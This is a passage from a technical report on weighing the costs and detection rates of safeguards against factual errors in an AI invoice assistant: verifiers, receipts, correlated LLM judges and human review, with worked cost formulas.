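An invoice assistant with every control described so far would be slow and expensive, and it would often withhold its answer. To choose among the controls, a company needs to know how much each one adds to these problems, how much harm an uncaught error does, and which errors the other controls already catch.

### Where the costs arise

Added delay and model calls are the easiest drawbacks of safeguards to measure. In Basu's test, looking up receipts added no charge, while asking the model twice added about 3 cents per request. Checking each claim's similarity to the tool's output added 1 cent and 1 to 2 seconds.

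Simple programs can sometimes replace a model for much less money. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation-checking programs, found that language models cost about 100 times as much per reference as rule-based tools. Letting a model search over several steps multiplied its cost by another two to five, without a proportional gain. One tool that never calls a language model performed about as well.

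An application can also save money by skipping checks it doesn't need. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* reports that about 35% of requests don't ask for facts, and that skipping them makes HaluGate's detection 72.2% more efficient. Skipping 35% of requests would normally save about 35% of the work, so the larger figure must depend on an unexplained factor, such as the skipped requests being longer.

Storage requirements are less well documented. A receipt takes up little space, but the tool output behind it can be large, and the runtime has to keep that output for later checks. *MemLineage* (2026), a system that tracks what each memory entry derives from, keeps deleted entries by design, so its store only grows. One version also makes an extra call to a small model each time it saves an entry.

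Engineering may cost more than all of these, but the studies don't report working hours. In Basu's system, a developer has to specify which of each tool's output fields count as facts. Chang and Geng leave each company to write rules for its own business. If preparing one tool takes two working days, preparing 30 takes 60, and the work has to be repeated for any tool that changes.

Controls can also withhold true answers or make them worse. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found 44 cases in which automatic correction did harm. Requiring a second verifier to agree before making a correction would have prevented 20 of these, but it would also have let through 50 of the 284 real hallucinations that the system had caught.

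### The controls side by side

| Control | What it checks | What it can't see | Measured overhead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the source afterwards (BLIP) | Which passage reproduces the answer | Text the model overlooked | 1.1 to 1.4 times the cost of the question; 4 to 10 seconds | Tests on existing documents |
| Values inserted by reference | Digits, names and quotations | Wrong pointers; false wording around the value | None reported | Small trials |
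| Verifier | Whether the evidence supports a claim | Errors in the evidence | $0.05 to $8.93 per 1,000 claims | Labelled benchmarks |
| Conformal filter | Whether a claim's score is high enough | Changes in the kind of question | 69% to 96% of claims removed at a 95% target | Small trials |
| Receipts | Whether a tool ran and what it returned | Errors in the tool's data | 12 milliseconds per reply | Injected errors |
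| Complete tool output | Limits, totals and estimates | Wrong data behind the tool | None reported | Defects from a live system, tested offline |
| Gate before stored records | Whether a change satisfies the rules | False records that the rules allow | 5.2% to 6.6% fewer operations per second | Scripted faults; 80 proposals from real models |
| Rules for memory | Whether a note has valid support | Missing links between entries | One small-model call per saved entry, in one version of *MemLineage* | Small trials |
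| Human review | Whatever the reviewer looks up | Facts missing from the material shown | 25 to 46 seconds per answer | Experiment with planted errors |

No row shows how many errors the control caught in everyday use. The overheads come from different machines, models and tasks, so they give only a rough order of magnitude.

### When a check pays

Let p be the share of claims that are false, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. An uncaught error costs L, handling a flag costs r, and running the check costs c. For each false claim it catches, the company pays r instead of L. For each false alarm, it pays r for nothing. The check is therefore worth running when

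$$p\,d\,(L-r) \;>\; c + (1-p)\,f\,r$$

Suppose 5% of claims are false, and a verifier detects 80% of false claims but also flags 10% of true ones. An undetected error costs $20, handling a flag costs $2, and each check costs 2 cents. Catching errors saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × (20 − 2) = $0.72 per claim, after paying to handle the correct flags. Running the check and handling false alarms costs an average of 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = $0.21 per claim, of which 19 cents is for false alarms. The net saving is therefore 51 cents per claim.

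A verifier's price therefore matters less than its false alarm rate. With the rates Do Rosario and Atef measured, and the other figures unchanged, the decision model Jev would save about 35 cents per claim and GPT-6 Astra about 25. Astra catches more errors, but its extra false alarms cost about 17 cents per claim, far more than the one cent for the check itself. Astra becomes the better choice only when an error costs more than about $42.

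Many companies can't put a figure on L, but they can work out how large it must be for the check to pay for itself, which is $7.25 in the example. If an error cost only $5, the verifier would lose about 9 cents per claim. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recommends the same approach for AI tools in general. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall as long as each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. A manager can usually judge whether a mistake would take more or less than ten hours to fix, even without knowing the exact time.

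### Adding a second check

If two checks each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If both miss the same errors, 20% still get through. A second check can also add false alarms. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 10% of true claims will together flag 19% of them.

Even an independent second check can cost more than it saves. After the verifier in the example removes the claims it flags, about 1.2% of the remaining claims are false. A second verifier, equally good and independent of the first, would lose about 5 cents per remaining claim because it would find few errors and raise nearly as many false alarms as the first. It would save money only if an error cost more than about $26.

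Language models' errors are far from independent. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. On those items, even a unanimous vote was wrong.

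Using a different kind of verifier doesn't necessarily help, as the mistakes shared by Jev and Astra suggested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared mistakes, so sending the cheap model's doubtful cases to the expensive one helped little.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to disagree. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But low overlap doesn't prove that the errors were independent. If two judges each erred independently on 20% of items, both would be wrong on about 11% of the items that at least one got wrong. An overlap of 16% or 21% could therefore be more than chance would produce, depending on the judges' error rates.

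A different model can still be a useful second reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between models. Some of the records for the same-model reviews are also unverified.

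Choosing different reviewer models does not help if they all lack the same fact. Jeffries had models from other companies judge false answers written by agents whose tool output was misleading about scope, completeness or uncertainty. The models accepted the answers in 585 of 628 verdicts (93%). For the invoice count, adding the missing total to the tool output would help more than a panel of nine verifiers.

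### Covering more claims

If a control can check 60% of errors and catches 90% of those, it catches 54% overall. Detection rates in published tests usually leave out the errors a control can't check. Tool receipts, for instance, can't refute a claim about a contract that no tool retrieved.

Suppose the company adds a weaker control that catches 80% of the errors it can check. The combined rate rises from 54% to 86% if the new control checks the other 40% of errors, but only to 58.8% if it checks the same 60%, even when the two controls miss errors independently. A company should therefore list the kinds of claims its application makes and find those that nothing checks before adding another verifier for claims that are already covered.

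In the invoice reply, a receipt lookup, an inserted total, a verifier that has the contract, and complete tool output would each catch a different one of the five errors. These controls overlap very little, so their combined detection rate is close to the sum of their individual rates.

### How well people catch errors

Companies often rely on a person to catch what the software misses. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls human review the slowest, most expensive and least scalable control, but gives no figures.

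In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers to questions about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had planted plausible errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another saw an explanation written by a language model.

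The table shows the average time per answer and two rates calculated from the published averages. The last two columns apply the decision rule with labour at $36 an hour, a 5% error rate and $2 for handling a rejected answer.

| Material shown | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Net gain if an error costs $20 | If it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | $0.03 | $6.66 |
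| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | $0.09 | $7.35 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% | $0.07 | $3.72 |

People who saw an explanation missed well over half of the errors. Their overall accuracy was still 80.8%, not significantly different from the 85.7% with the full article, because they accepted nearly all the right answers. A company that tracked only overall accuracy could therefore miss how many errors were getting through. Review is barely worthwhile with any of the three when errors do little harm, but when errors do serious harm, using the explanation saves a few seconds and loses most of the benefit.

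The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and they told participants that a different AI would check the answer. A model told to assess answers neutrally might mislead people less. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, and nearly a third of the answers were wrong. People who review mostly correct answers may pay less attention, so the 81% could be too optimistic for an application with a 5% error rate.

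Still, the result matters for combining layers, because a reviewer who first reads a verifier's reasons for wrongly approving a claim is no longer an independent check. The application should show the relevant passage before, or instead of, the verifier's assessment. For answers that needed a list or summary, accuracy was highest with the full article, so the reviewer also needs a way to open the whole source.

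Links to sources don't always help readers find errors. In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' study of basketball reports, links made checking faster, but readers found no more errors than they did without them. A citation makes a claim easier to check, but the reader still has to compare it with the source.

### Effort, time and trust

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if doing so required extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If approving a late-fee letter takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the company should expect more wrong letters to go out.

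In a US survey from May 2025, about 75% of people who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). The survey didn't measure how thoroughly they checked or what they caught. Professional reviewers may not check very thoroughly. Of 30 academic reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite*, 76.7% didn't thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a paper they reviewed.

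Evidence on how time pressure affects reviewers is weak. Kelley and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically about AI output. The survey relies on self-reports, and no controlled experiment seems to have measured how many more errors reviewers miss under a deadline. Kelley and colleagues also note that there is little research on how people check AI output in ordinary settings.

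Trusting a model too much can make work look more efficient than it is. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants used a model on a task just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on briefs that contained nine figures each. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, it let none through. The test involved no people, but a manager who tells staff that the assistant is "almost always right" could have a similar effect.

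Any human review step should therefore specify how much checking it requires. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often recommends human oversight without stating who reviews, what evidence they see or whether they can overrule the system. For example, "Ana compares each fee with the contract clause on screen and can cancel the letter" answers those questions, while "The finance team reviews all letters" leaves them open.

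### Evidence from live use

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same live application with and without one of these controls. Most of the detection rates come from planted errors or benchmarks, and the few reports from customers come through vendors. Studies of deployed products, such as those of coding sessions and Google's AI Overviews, count failures but don't measure how many a control would have prevented. Jeffries comes closest to such a comparison, but tested the better wording outside the live system.

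The best field experiments on AI at work measure how long the work takes. METR had experienced open-source developers work on 246 real issues, some with early-2025 AI tools and some without. The developers took 19% longer with AI. Lijo reanalysed the data and got 19% or 24%, depending on the method of averaging. The data are consistent with the tools having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. The tools have changed a great deal since, and the experiment didn't test whether a safeguard would have caught more mistakes.

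A company could run the missing experiment with fairly little work. It would turn a safeguard on for a random half of replies, then have someone check a sample of claims from each half without knowing which half they came from. It would need about 320 independent claims from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of false claims from 5% to 1.2%. At two minutes per claim, checking them would take around 21 hours.

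### What keeps its value as models improve

A verifier becomes less useful as the model it checks makes fewer mistakes. In the worked example, once the model's error rate falls below about 1.5%, handling the verifier's false alarms costs more than the errors it prevents would. The verifier may improve too, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more of the same errors as each other. A better verifier may therefore share more of the model's remaining mistakes.

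Exact lookups remain worthwhile at lower error rates because they use few resources and raise few false alarms. With Basu's reported rates, a receipt check would be worthwhile until the error rate fell to about 0.5%. A lookup that never flagged a true claim would be worthwhile at almost any error rate.

The gate in front of stored records gives the same guarantee, and its rules take the same work to maintain, whether the model is weak or strong. A better model will trigger the gate less often, but companies may also let better models make more changes without supervision. If the error rate falls by four fifths and the number of changes rises tenfold, the number of false proposals doubles.

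Complete tool output remains valuable as models improve, because a model can't report a total it never received. As other errors become rarer, missing or outdated data will probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct replies may also be less likely to question the total.

Human review becomes the main limit on speed. In the workflow for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks, an expert reviews every output. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, even if the model never made a mistake. The GDPval paper reports a speed-up of only 1.12 to 1.39 times when the time to redo failed work is included.

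Lijo also argues that better models won't necessarily lead to fewer errors in finished work. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error that is present, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600. Checking then saves time on average as long as more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a reviewer who minimises total time responds to a better model by checking less, and about 0.85% of finished drafts still contain an error. This exact result assumes, among other simplifications, that each draft has at most one important error. A company that wants to stop checking would need 352 consecutive drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

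In Lijo's model, faster checking reduces the errors that get through. If the reviewer could find an error in one minute instead of five, the rate would fall from 0.85% to about 0.17%. A provenance record that opens the right clause of the right version of the contract could save about that much time, however good the model becomes.
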